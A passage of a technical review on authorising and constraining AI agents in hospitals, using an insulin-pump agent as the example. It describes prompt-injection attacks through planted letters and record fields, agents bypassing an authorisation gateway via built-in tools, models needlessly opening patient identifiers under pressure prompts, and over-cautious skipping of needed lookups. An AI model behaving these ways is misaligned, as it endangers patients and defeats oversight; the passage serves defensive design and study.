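| Limits | 0 to 10 units per hour, in steps of at most 1 | The requested rate fits, given the pump's actual current rate |
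| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Its own clock shows an earlier time |
| Number of uses | One, with a unique token number | The number is not on the list of used tokens; the server adds it before acting |

Most of this follows the format that Cruz (2026) proposed for agents in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*. The format's standard limits cover things like requests per hour and permitted websites. A hospital would have to define its own fields for the patient, the dose and the number of uses, and make sure that every receiver enforces them. If the hospital runs two pump servers, they need to share one list of used tokens, or the agent could use the same token once at each.

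Cruz recommends that tokens permitting high-risk changes expire after five minutes, and allows 15 at most. The physician's permission lasts much longer, so the agent has to keep requesting new tokens from the authorisation server. This is useful because the server can stop issuing them at any time.

Cruz's rules forbid a receiver that refuses a call from revealing the limit the call broke, since that could help attackers. This may cause trouble in a hospital, where an agent that mistakenly requested 25 instead of 2.5 would be told only that its request violated a constraint, making the missing decimal point harder to find.

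### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. If an attacker finds an unused insulin token in a log file, the pump server will accept it from the attacker's computer until it expires. The 12 access keys that Maiti found in one agent's start-up file have the same weakness and lack the token's short lifetime. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using such fixed keys for agents because they don't identify who holds them and are hard to replace.

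The alternative is to bind the token to a private key that the holder must prove it has. OAuth has a standard for this called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession":

1. The agent's program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It shows the authorisation server that it has the private key. The server writes a hash of the public key into the token. A hash is a short value computed from some data, and in practice no other data will produce the same one.
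3. With each call, the program sends the token, the public key and a short statement that it has signed with the private key. The statement contains the address of the call, the time and a number that the program never uses again.
4. The pump server checks that the public key matches the hash in the token and that the signature matches the public key.

An attacker who copies the token can't sign a new statement. They could copy an old statement too, but Cruz limits its life to 60 seconds, and the server can refuse a statement whose number it has already received. The statement does not cover the contents of the call, so the server could not use it to detect that somebody had changed 2.5 to 25. Kasselman and colleagues describe another method, in which the agent also signs a hash of the contents.

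A token can also be bound to the encrypted connection using mutual TLS, in which the programs at both ends prove their identity with certificates. Mutual TLS is well established, but it proves identity only within a single connection. If the insulin agent connects to the gateway and the gateway opens a new connection to the pump server, the pump server has proof of the gateway's identity but not the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend signing the requests themselves where traffic passes through intermediaries.

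Neither method helps once an attacker controls the agent's program, because the program will sign whatever the attacker wants. Special hardware can stop the attacker from copying the key, but the attacker can still use the key through the program.

### Passing authority to a second agent

Suppose the insulin agent hands the actual change of rate to a pump agent, which the pump's manufacturer supplies. The insulin agent could simply pass on its own token, if the token isn't bound to a key. The pump agent would then have all of the insulin agent's authority, and the records wouldn't show which of them had acted. OAuth's token exchange avoids this:

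1. The insulin agent sends its token to the authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the pump agent.
2. The server checks that the original token is still valid and permits delegation.
3. It issues a new token for patient A with a maximum step of 0.5 instead of 1 and half the lifetime. The new token lists both agents in order and contains the number of the original token.
4. The pump server checks the list of agents, the number of times the authority has changed hands, and the narrower limits.

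Under Cruz's rules, the authorisation server may never add a permission that the original token lacks, and it must reduce at least one of the permitted actions, the limits, the lifetime or the number of further handovers. A shorter lifetime alone would satisfy this, so the pump agent could still receive the full dose limits unless the hospital's policy sets lower ones.

Narrower tokens also don't limit the total across tokens. Cruz counts requests separately for each token and recommends that the receiver clear the count when the token expires, so an hourly limit would reset with every five-minute token. The gateway still has to keep one total for each pump. The design in Zhu and Wang's *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds up everything that comes from the same original authority, so obtaining another grant doesn't reset a limit.

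The pump agent can also gain authority through credentials of its own. Suppose its account on the hospital's cloud platform can set every pump in the building. If it uses that account instead of the delegated token, none of the limits for patient A apply. Zhu and Wang study a related problem, in which an agent obtains a new resource that carries more rights than expected. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one read-only cloud computer. The order, price and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential.

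Their system quarantines anything new, checks with the provider what the new item can do, and releases it only if that fits the original permission. In their tests, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote the sequences themselves, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows the design. The approach also depends on the provider to report rights accurately and on every use of the resource passing through the system.

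### Withdrawing authority

Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires, and it never takes effect everywhere at once. Suppose the physician withdraws the insulin permission at 2:00:00, one second after the agent received a five-minute token.

When the physician withdraws permission, the authorisation server immediately stops issuing tokens, but the last one is still valid. Cruz sets a target of 60 seconds for revoking it, with 30 for the authorisation server to notify every receiver and 30 for the receivers to act. If the notice never reaches the pump server, the token stays valid until it expires at 2:04:59. Cruz also lets receivers accept a token up to five minutes after it expires, because clocks on different machines can differ. In the worst case, the pump server would accept the token until 2:09:59, almost ten minutes after the withdrawal.

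The number of uses then matters more than the expiry time. With a single-use token, the agent can change the rate only once more, by at most 1 unit per hour. With unlimited uses, it could raise the rate from 2.0 to the ceiling of 10 in eight calls, which might take a few seconds.

The pump server could instead ask the authorisation server about each token before acting on it. This nearly closes the gap, but it delays every call and blocks all calls while the authorisation server is down. Zhu and Wang give each authority a version number and raise it when the authority is revoked. Their system checks the number again as it uses up a single-use permit, which leaves very little time in which it could accept an outdated permit.

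When a server revokes a token, Cruz's proposal allows it to cancel any derived tokens passed to other agents, but doesn't require it to, so the pump agent could keep working after the insulin agent had lost its authority. Kasselman and colleagues rely mainly on short token lifetimes, which they regard as an alternative to explicit revocation. That seems reasonable for reading records, but less so for giving a drug that can do harm before the token expires.

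Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has raised the rate to 3.0, the pump will continue at 3.0 until somebody changes it.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Many older systems accept only a fixed key or a password, and an agent that has one can leak it. Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to credentials, because planted text could persuade it to reveal them. A credential proxy makes this possible. It is a separate program that holds the keys and adds them to requests:

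1. The agent sends the proxy a request that contains no key.
2. The proxy checks where the request is going and whether the agent is sending too many requests or too much data.
3. It adds the key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the answer without the key.

An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still send requests through the proxy. A proxy with only these checks would add the key to a request for 25 units, so it also needs a gateway's policy.

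Maiti designed such a proxy for the nine agents at his healthcare technology company. They appear to do development, operations and security work, not patient care. An audit on 11 March 2026 found four high-severity problems on three of the nine machines: the file with 12 keys, two openly readable credential files, and a key for Amazon's cloud in another start-up file. The company fixed all four the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and restricting access to the credential files. Maiti doesn't list replacing the keys among the fixes, so any key that someone had already copied might still have worked.

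An AI agent with login access to all nine machines carried out the audit. Maiti recognises that this access makes the agent the most valuable target in the fleet. The agent writes to logs that it cannot alter, which would help an investigation but wouldn't stop an attacker from using its access.

The study gives little evidence that the proposed defences work. It had no comparison group of unprotected agents. Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and the founder of nFactor Technologies. He describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated stages run from 3 February to 11 March, about five weeks. By the end, the deployment had still not moved to the credential proxy, and keys were stored in restricted files. He counts nine of eleven known attack patterns as covered, but he matched defences to attacks on paper and did not run the attacks.

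### Linking each action to a person's message

A proxy protects the keys but doesn't establish who is instructing the agent. In a shared hospital chat, anyone could write that the physician has approved a higher rate. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses this by giving each user a separate secret key and running a gateway on another machine, to which the agent has no credentials.

When the physician writes to the agent, the physician's software computes a message authentication code over the physician's identity, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a random number. The gateway checks that the message is no more than five minutes old, that the code is correct and that the random number has not been used before. It then records the physician as the session's active user. Each tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions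 of the person who sent it, so a false claim of approval in the text has no effect on those permissions.

Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times each on 15 AI models. The models that completed the whole set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls went through, which Kodathala acknowledges follows directly from a policy that denies the tools involved to anyone but the owner.

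Kodathala's comparison on nine cases from Shapira and colleagues' study of misbehaving agents is more useful. The full system blocked all nine, while a version that checked only a call's arguments, in the style of Uchibeke's gateway, blocked four. In the five it missed, someone posed as the owner to use a tool the owner was allowed to use, and no rule about arguments can distinguish the impostor from the owner. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler version for this test instead of running Uchibeke's software.

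The results were less favourable on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The two models tested resisted all 20 attacks without the gateway, so it had almost nothing to prevent. It did block seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Both effects came from a list of approved recipients, not from the identity check. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds to evaluate, but reaching a separate machine would add network time.

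Kodathala also found that an agent can easily bypass the gateway. In tests with two agent programs, the model used the programs' built-in command-line, file and web tools whenever they were still enabled, and never called the gateway. The design's strongest remedy is to keep all secrets on the gateway's machine and add them to a call only after the gateway has authorised it, so that tools outside the gateway have no keys to use.

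Two problems remain for the insulin agent. If it reads a planted referral letter while working for the physician, any calls the letter triggers are made with the physician's authority, so they pass the identity check. A verified message is also valid only for a limited time, so an agent that works unattended for 12 hours would need either a very long limit or a physician who keeps sending messages.

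The shared secret keys also allow the gateway to compute the same codes itself, so an outside investigator who doesn't trust the hospital can't treat the record as proof. NIST, the United States standards agency, says the sharing of health information needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence that the sender can't later deny. Digital signatures would provide it, but they would require managing a private key for each user.

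### Draft standards for agents

The agent formats described above are still proposals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, publishes proposals as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. Cruz's draft expired in August 2026. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further. An IETF working group on the identity of programs adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which is the group's working text and not a standard.

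Several other drafts were current in early December 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines key-bound tokens with token exchange and adds no new token fields. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a group of agents share one authorisation, with limits on the group and on each member. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent to delegation through several agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), which has co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would not apply to an agent acting for a physician.

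The IETF's OAuth group formally took up authorisation for agents in June 2026. Its new charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), covers agents that act for users across several organisations' systems. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant had found 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation. Another objected that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. The group discussed several proposals in September, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that this doesn't mean it accepted them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that how to identify agents was still a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting.

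The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and call tools, is moving faster than government guidance. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements to how the protocol's July version uses OAuth. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February 2026, still treats as open questions what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and revoke its keys.

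The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told NIST that many of the risks come from poor management of trust, such as improvised lists of approved programs and weak ways to revoke access. Better formats may therefore not solve the main problem. A hospital can improve how it manages trust with existing standards for token exchange, proof of possession and revocation. The fields for patient and dose are harder because they have no common standard, so the hospital and its suppliers will have to agree on them.

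### Logs that reveal tampering

After an incident, investigators need to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that each log entry include the agent, the user, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time, as well as any revocation and its cause. United States health privacy law already requires records of activity in systems that hold patient data. But someone with enough access can edit an ordinary log file.

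A hash-chained log makes such edits visible. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and the gateway computes the new entry's hash from its contents and that earlier hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:00, allowed, pump 4 to 2.5 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2:30, refused, pump 4 to 25 | 7c1e | a940 |
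| 3 | 3:00, allowed, pump 4 to 3.0 | a940 | 3fd2 |

Suppose someone wants to hide the faulty request and changes 25 to 2.5 in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 is now different, but entry 3 still contains a940, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 with the hash of a missing entry. Swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

The chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log. That person could change entry 2 and recompute the hashes for entries 2 and 3, and the log would still look consistent. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain of two. To detect either change, the hospital has to store the latest hash somewhere its own administrators can't change. If it sends 3fd2 to an outside service at 3:05, any later version of the log without that hash must have been altered. Someone could still rewrite entries made since the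 last copy, which with hourly copies means up to an hour of records.

Kodathala's log also lets the hospital erase personal data and still verify the log, because the gateway stores the full details in encrypted form and puts only a hash of them in the chain. This may not fully protect short messages, because someone who suspects that a message said "set pump 4 to 2.5" can hash that text and compare the result with the stored hash.

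An intact chain proves that the remaining entries are unaltered and in their original order, up to the last hash stored outside. It doesn't prove that the times are right, since those come from the gateway's clock. It also doesn't prove that the pump changed its rate. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a decision and leaves the agent's program to carry out the action, so "allowed" means the agent had permission at 2:00, but the command might still have failed on the way.

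The chain also can't show whether anything happened outside the gateway. When the models in Kodathala's tests used their built-in tools, the gateway received no call and logged nothing. In a hospital, the three entries above would still be valid if a command were sent straight to the pump. To find that command, the hospital would have to compare the gateway's log with the pump's own record of rate changes and look for a change with no matching entry.

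Even a complete log can accurately record a mistake. If the increase to 2.5 at 2:00 was based on blood drawn from the arm with the glucose drip, entry 1 will still pass every check. An investigator could discover the error only if the log identified the blood sample and someone had recorded which arm it came from.

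## Limiting which patient records an agent can read

The insulin policy restricts what the agent can do to the pump, but not what it can read. Reading needs its own controls, because a hospital can stop a pump or revoke a token but can't take back a diagnosis that has reached an outsider. Patient A's record contains the blood sugar readings the agent needs, but it may also contain a home address, psychiatric notes and an HIV test.

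### What encryption protects

Hospitals can encrypt records in storage and in transit. With encryption in storage, a thief who takes a disk or backup can't read it without the key. Encryption in transit protects data moving between programs from anyone listening on the network.

Encrypting data in storage and in transit does not restrain an agent that is entitled to the data. When the insulin agent requests a record, the database decrypts it, the connection encrypts it again, and the agent's program decrypts it on arrival, so the model receives ordinary text. If a planted referral letter leads the agent to send that text to an outside address, the text will probably travel over an encrypted connection as well. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that companies built such controls to stop data from crossing a boundary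 without permission, not to govern what an agent does with the access it has.

### Separate keys and key release

If one key decrypts the whole database, any program that can use the key can read everything. A hospital could instead encrypt each patient's record with its own key, or use a separate key for each field in each record. The key for patient A's blood sugar would then not decrypt patient A's psychiatric notes or patient B's blood sugar. But with 500,000 patients and 20 fields per record, the hospital would have 10 million keys.

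To manage so many keys, a system can store each one next to the data it unlocks, after encrypting it with a master key that only a separate key service holds. The key service can then make decryption depend on an authorisation check:

1. The insulin agent requests patient A's blood sugar readings and presents its token.
2. The record server finds the encrypted readings and the encrypted key beside them.
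3. It sends that key and the agent's token to the key service.
4. The key service checks the patient, the kind of data and the expiry time. If they all fit, it decrypts the key and returns it.
5. The record server decrypts the readings, sends them to the agent and deletes its copy of the key.

An attacker who copies the database gets nothing readable, and one who takes over the record server can decrypt only the data whose keys the key service releases. The key service can also log every release. But the hospital depends on the key service for every read. If the record server keeps keys in memory to save time, it can go on decrypting after the physician has withdrawn permission. Separate keys limit access only if the data is stored separately. If a nurse has typed a psychiatric diagnosis into a note about meals, anyone with the key for that note can read the diagnosis too.

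### Protected hardware and its cost

An AI model can't normally work on encrypted text, so the data must be readable while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this exposes prompts and answers to whoever operates the computer, which matters to a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company. A trusted execution environment is hardware that encrypts the memory in use with keys the operator never has.

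Before sending any data, the hospital can check what is running inside, a process called attestation. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start, and the hospital compares that measurement with the expected value. In Asad and Grunseid's set-up, which combines an Intel processor with Nvidia graphics chips, each graphics chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

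Protection slows the model down, but estimates of how much differ widely. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's Blackwell chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They traced much of the difference to the encrypted channel that carries instructions to the chip. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions for every step of text generation, a step took 2.41 times as long with protection on, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled those instructions into one.

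Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older Nvidia chip for Mozilla. At a steady rate of requests, the delay before the first piece of text rose by 21.8% for a smaller model and 27.8% for a larger one. They advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports an overhead of only about 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the software and workload. Even the larger delays would hardly matter for an insulin agent that acts every few minutes, but a hospital that uses AI to draft thousands of notes a day would have to pay for the extra machines.

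These tests measured speed and did not assess security. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection worked, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off. Protected hardware also hides data only from the operator, so a model running inside it still receives every record the agent retrieves.

### Filtering before retrieval

A hospital can limit what the model sees by making the record server return only the permitted fields. If the hospital instead removes forbidden details from the agent's answer, the model has still read the whole record.

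Patient data can still leak if only the agent's answer is filtered. The agent can put a diagnosis into a tool call that the filter doesn't check, or store it in a memory file. If an outside company hosts the model, that company has already received the record. The filter also can't remove the influence of a psychiatric history on advice that doesn't mention it.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that checks outgoing messages and can also let the agent work without seeing the contents of protected records. The agent can list the records by number and category. To share one, the agent names the recipient and the purpose, and if the system approves, the system supplies the content to deliver. This would suit an agent that forwards laboratory results to a clinic, since it doesn't have to read them, but not the insulin agent, which needs the actual numbers. The list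 of categories can itself reveal private information, such as the fact that a patient has a psychiatric note.

### How often agents open identifying data they don't need

An agent may read something sensitive and never mention it, so a hospital that checks only its agents' answers can't tell how much they read. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured this in 374,000 trials with five AI models. They generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the identifying details with unique false values, which they could search for in the agents' answers.

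Each agent had three tools. One returned ten identifying fields, including name, address and social security number. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. Five of the nine tasks required only clinical data: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four required an identifying detail, such as a date of birth or an insurance number.

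Lee and colleagues also varied the agent's standing instructions and the user's request. The instructions came in four versions: no privacy rule, a sentence about using identifiers only when strictly necessary, a full institutional policy modelled on the "minimum necessary" standard in United States health privacy law, and a version that urged the agent to gather everything. The request came in seven forms. One was plain, and the other six added pressure, such as a claim to be a senior auditor, a supposed emergency, an order to ignore privacy rules, or a false statement that someone had approved every tool call.

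In each trial, the agent first chose its tools, then wrote an answer from what they returned, with no further calls allowed. The table gives results for the five clinical tasks. The first two columns of figures are for trials without the instruction to gather everything.

| Model | Opened identifying data needlessly | Did so without any trace in the answer | Without a trace, under the strictest policy |
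|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% with no privacy rule, otherwise 0% | 0.5% with no privacy rule, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the first three rows are higher than they would be in everyday use, because six of the seven requests put pressure on the model. Those three models opened identifying data needlessly in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with the plain request, but in 43% to 76% with the false claim of approval.

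Stricter instructions reduced access to identifying data but didn't eliminate it. The three models opened such data in 13.8% to 96.9% of clinical test runs when urged to gather everything, compared with 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest policy. Someone checking only the answers would have missed 48% to 93% of the needless accesses under that policy. The accesses that didn't show in the answers under that policy all came from requests in which the user overrode the rules or claimed approval. Privacy instructions can also make an agent too cautious. Under the one-sentence rule, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

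Lee and colleagues then tested a check that runs before each call. They put 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy through three gates. None of the gates received the identifying data itself.

| Gate | Needless calls allowed, of 1,356 | Necessary calls blocked, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judging its own calls | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judging them | 0% | 0.574% |
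| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule is perfect by design, since it used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed identifiers. The two AI gates also had an advantage, because their instructions included the criterion behind those labels. A hospital would have to write its own criterion, and its gate would probably make more mistakes with unfamiliar requests. A hospital could still apply a simple fixed rule by leaving the identity tool out of any workflow that it knows never needs identifiers.

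The experiment has other limits. The researchers decided without a clinician which tasks needed identifiers. They didn't test planted text in the records, repeated attempts after a refusal, or a real hospital's permission system. They ran two of the five models only once, with the original wording of each request, and the models' reasoning settings differed, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

Real records don't always separate identifying details from clinical information. A free-text note might read "spoke to Mrs Jones's daughter at home", so an agent that opens it for clinical reasons also gets identifying details. Removing the identity tool wouldn't prevent this. The study also didn't count needless reading of clinical data, so an agent that opened every laboratory result to answer a question about one of them would have had a perfect score.

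### SMART on FHIR permissions

Many hospitals already have a way to restrict what a connected program can read. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard format for health data, divides a record into types. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a health record system, gives its agents tools that correspond to these types. "Observation" covers laboratory results and vital signs, "MedicationRequest" covers medication orders, and "DocumentReference" covers clinical notes.

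SMART on FHIR is the matching standard for connecting applications to records, and United States regulation requires every certified record system to support it. It uses OAuth, and its permissions are known as scopes. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the specification from the organisation that publishes both standards, defines how to write them. In shortened form, the insulin agent's scope might be:

```
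patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
```

The first word limits access to a single patient, whom the record system identifies separately when the application starts. "Observation" is the type of data, "rs" allows reading and searching, and the last part narrows the scope to laboratory results. A scope that begins with "user" instead covers every patient whose data the clinician can access. One that begins with "system" is for programs that run with no user present, such as an agent working overnight, but it could give the agent access to the whole hospital's laboratory results.

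The record system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement, as SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) point out. An agent with read-only scopes can't place an order through that connection, even if it has been persuaded to try. SMART Health IT, which created the standard, recommends that the United States Food and Drug Administration expect makers of AI devices to document which scopes they request and why.

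The scopes are still too coarse for many agent tasks. The insulin agent needs blood sugar results, but the scope above also covers the HIV test. The syntax can express narrower limits, such as one particular test, but a hospital's record system may not support them. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets the minimum for United States systems, requires only broad categories, three for diagnoses and health problems and five for observations. Clinical notes form a single category, which the guide recommends but doesn't require. An agent that needs yesterday's nutrition note may therefore get the psychiatric notes too.

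Write permissions have the same weakness. HL7 gives the example of an application that should only add blood pressure readings but whose scope lets it add any kind of observation. A wildcard scope, which covers every type of data, extends to types that the hospital adds later, such as genetic results. Scopes also aren't tied to a task, a weakness that Sharma and colleagues describe in OAuth. While its token is valid, the insulin agent could read laboratory results unrelated to insulin.

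Users can also undermine the narrower scopes, because according to HL7 they often choose "select all" when it is offered. A hospital can avoid this by fixing an agent's scopes when it registers the agent. If the scopes are still too broad, the gateway can filter the results before the agent sees them.

*SMART Permission Tickets*, an unofficial draft that still changes regularly, proposes a signed ticket that sets an upper limit on the records an application can receive. The record holder grants only the requested access that both the ticket and local policy allow. The ticket's issuer can leave out clinical notes so that a person reviews them first, or limit the records to a range of dates. The basic ticket contains no rules for especially sensitive data, and it doesn't control what the recipient does with the records afterwards.

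### Dividing the work among several agents

A hospital can also split a task so that no single agent needs the whole record. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tests this on an application that writes medical reports, using synthetic patients and real chest X-rays from a public collection. It follows TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research firm Gartner.

In the original design, one agent had all the tools and received all the data. The application assembled the agent's instructions on the user's computer, where a logged-in user could alter them. It also used one conversation for all users, so an attacker could ask about a previous request and get another patient's report.

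The new design has four agents. A router chooses which of the others to use and sees no patient data. A second agent looks up the patient, a third compares X-rays without seeing the patient's personal details, and a fourth writes the report. A fixed list sets which tools each agent may call, and the software blocks calls to any others. The hospital's server assembles the instructions, and each agent starts afresh for every request. A filter checks the request for suspicious text before any agent reads it.

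Kearns tried three routes of attack, with 20 scenarios for each. He altered the request on its way from the user's computer, wrote instructions into the free-text fields of the patient's record, and planted instructions in the X-ray records that the agent retrieves for comparison. Across five small AI models, attacks on the request succeeded 59% of the time against the single agent. These attacks don't apply to the new design because the server ignores that part of the request. With the new design, the success rate fell from 42% to 25% for attacks through the free-text fields, and from 31% to 10% for attacks through the X-ray records.

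The gains depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's aim | Trials of each design | Successes, single agent | Successes, divided agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a free-text field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis through an X-ray record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 10 | 0 |

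Seven of the original nine disclosures included a patient's record, but none of the three remaining disclosures did. In six of the seven tool attacks that the new design stopped, the model still tried the forbidden call, and the list of permitted tools blocked it.

Changing the diagnosis through a free-text field worked almost as well as before. The agent that writes the report has to read the clinical notes and state a diagnosis, so the attack needs no access beyond what the task requires. Two planted notes that looked like a physician's instructions succeeded against every model in both designs. Kearns suggests copying the result of the X-ray analysis straight into the report so the language model can't change it, but he hasn't tested this.

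The divided design also produced better reports. Across 800 reports, the share that met all of Kearns's accuracy criteria rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. Ordinary reports cost 5% to 20% more, depending on the model. The longer Covid-19 reports cost between 6% less and 14% more with four of the models, and 51% more with the fifth. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from narrower access. Kearns changed everything at once and could link at most 12 of the 43 attacks that stopped working to a particular control: six to the list of tools and up to six to the filter. Moving the instructions off the user's computer might have protected a single agent just as well against attacks on the request. He also scored the attacks alone, knowing which design he was looking at, and sorted them by aim only after he had the results. The fall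 from seven disclosed patient records to none is still encouraging, because dividing the data is meant to prevent such disclosures.

### When narrow access hides an important fact

Clinicians may object that an agent with less information will make worse decisions. Suppose the insulin agent can read laboratory results but not medication orders. A doctor stops patient A's steroid, which had been raising their blood sugar. The patient will soon need less insulin, but the agent raises the rate because the latest reading is high. Access to medication orders could have prevented the mistake.

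Xu's survey warns that leaving out an allergy, a laboratory result or a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) can do more harm than a wrong sentence. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) criticises systems that refuse access by default, because they may not guarantee that clinicians can later read the records they wrote, and argues that strict rules need an exception for emergencies.

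There is little direct evidence about agents. For each of the three models that regularly opened identifying data, Lee and colleagues found no clear difference in completeness between answers from trials in which the agent had opened it and those in which it hadn't. This is reassuring about withholding names and addresses, although a patient's address was unlikely to improve a kidney assessment anyway. Kearns's reports became more accurate even though each agent saw less, but the agents together still had the information the report needed. Neither experiment withheld a relevant clinical fact, so the objection still applies to medication, diagnoses and notes.

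HL7's specification allows a server to leave out records that the user isn't allowed to see and still report that the search succeeded. An agent that asks for allergies and receives an empty list can't tell whether the patient has none or the server has withheld them. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises patient records, lists omitting relevant facts among its main risks and recommends reporting missing data explicitly.

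Physicians could list the facts the insulin agent must have before it changes a rate, such as recent blood sugar, feeding, kidney function and any steroid. If the agent can't read one of them, the gateway would refuse any increase and alert a nurse. The hospital could also give the agent a conclusion, such as "steroid stopped today", instead of the full medication list. Lee and colleagues recommend a logged way to override a refusal, since people may otherwise bypass the control.

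Telling the agent that something is missing can itself reveal private information. A notice that the server has withheld a psychiatric note reveals that the patient has one. A vaguer notice, such as "this record is incomplete", reveals less, but it would apply to so many patients that nurses might start to ignore it.

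## Signed and encrypted commands to medical devices and industrial equipment

The gateway's decision protects a patient only if the pump accepts commands only from the gateway. If an infusion pump accepts any correctly formatted message, anyone who can reach it over the network can set it to run at 25 units per hour. The pump itself therefore has to check that each command came from the gateway, has not been altered and is not a repeat of an earlier command.

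### How a pump checks a command

In the insulin example, the pump server and pump 4 share a secret key, K. When the server turns an approved tool call into a command, it computes a message authentication code, or tag, and attaches it:

```
tag = MAC(K, device identity || command || counter || expiry)
```

`||` means the server joins the fields end to end. The identity specifies one pump, the counter rises by one with every command, and the expiry is the time after which the pump must reject the command. Each field needs a fixed length, because otherwise a rate of 10 with counter 118 and a rate of 1 with counter 0118 would both give "10118", and a tag made for one would also be valid for the other.

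Suppose the last command the pump accepted was number 117. The server now sends command 118, which sets pump 4 to 2.5 and expires at 2:00:30. The pump does the following:

1. It checks that the identity is its own.
2. It computes the tag again with its copy of K and compares the result with the tag it received.
3. It checks that 118 is higher than 117.
4. It checks that its clock shows a time before 2:00:30.
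5. It saves 118 as the latest counter, in memory that survives a power cut.
6. It passes the rate to its safety limits, which may still refuse it.

| Message that arrives | Tag | Counter and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command 118, unaltered | Matches | 118 is above 117, and the time is before 2:00:30 | The rate becomes 2.5 |
| Command 118, with 2.5 changed to 25 | Doesn't match | Not reached | The pump refuses |
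| Command 118 again, after command 119 has lowered the rate to 1.5 | Matches | 118 is below 119 | The pump refuses and stays at 1.5 |
| Command 118, which an attacker held back until 2:10 | Matches | 118 is above 117, but the time is too late | The pump refuses |

The last case is why a command has an expiry as well as a counter. The pump has never received the delayed command, so the command's counter still looks new.

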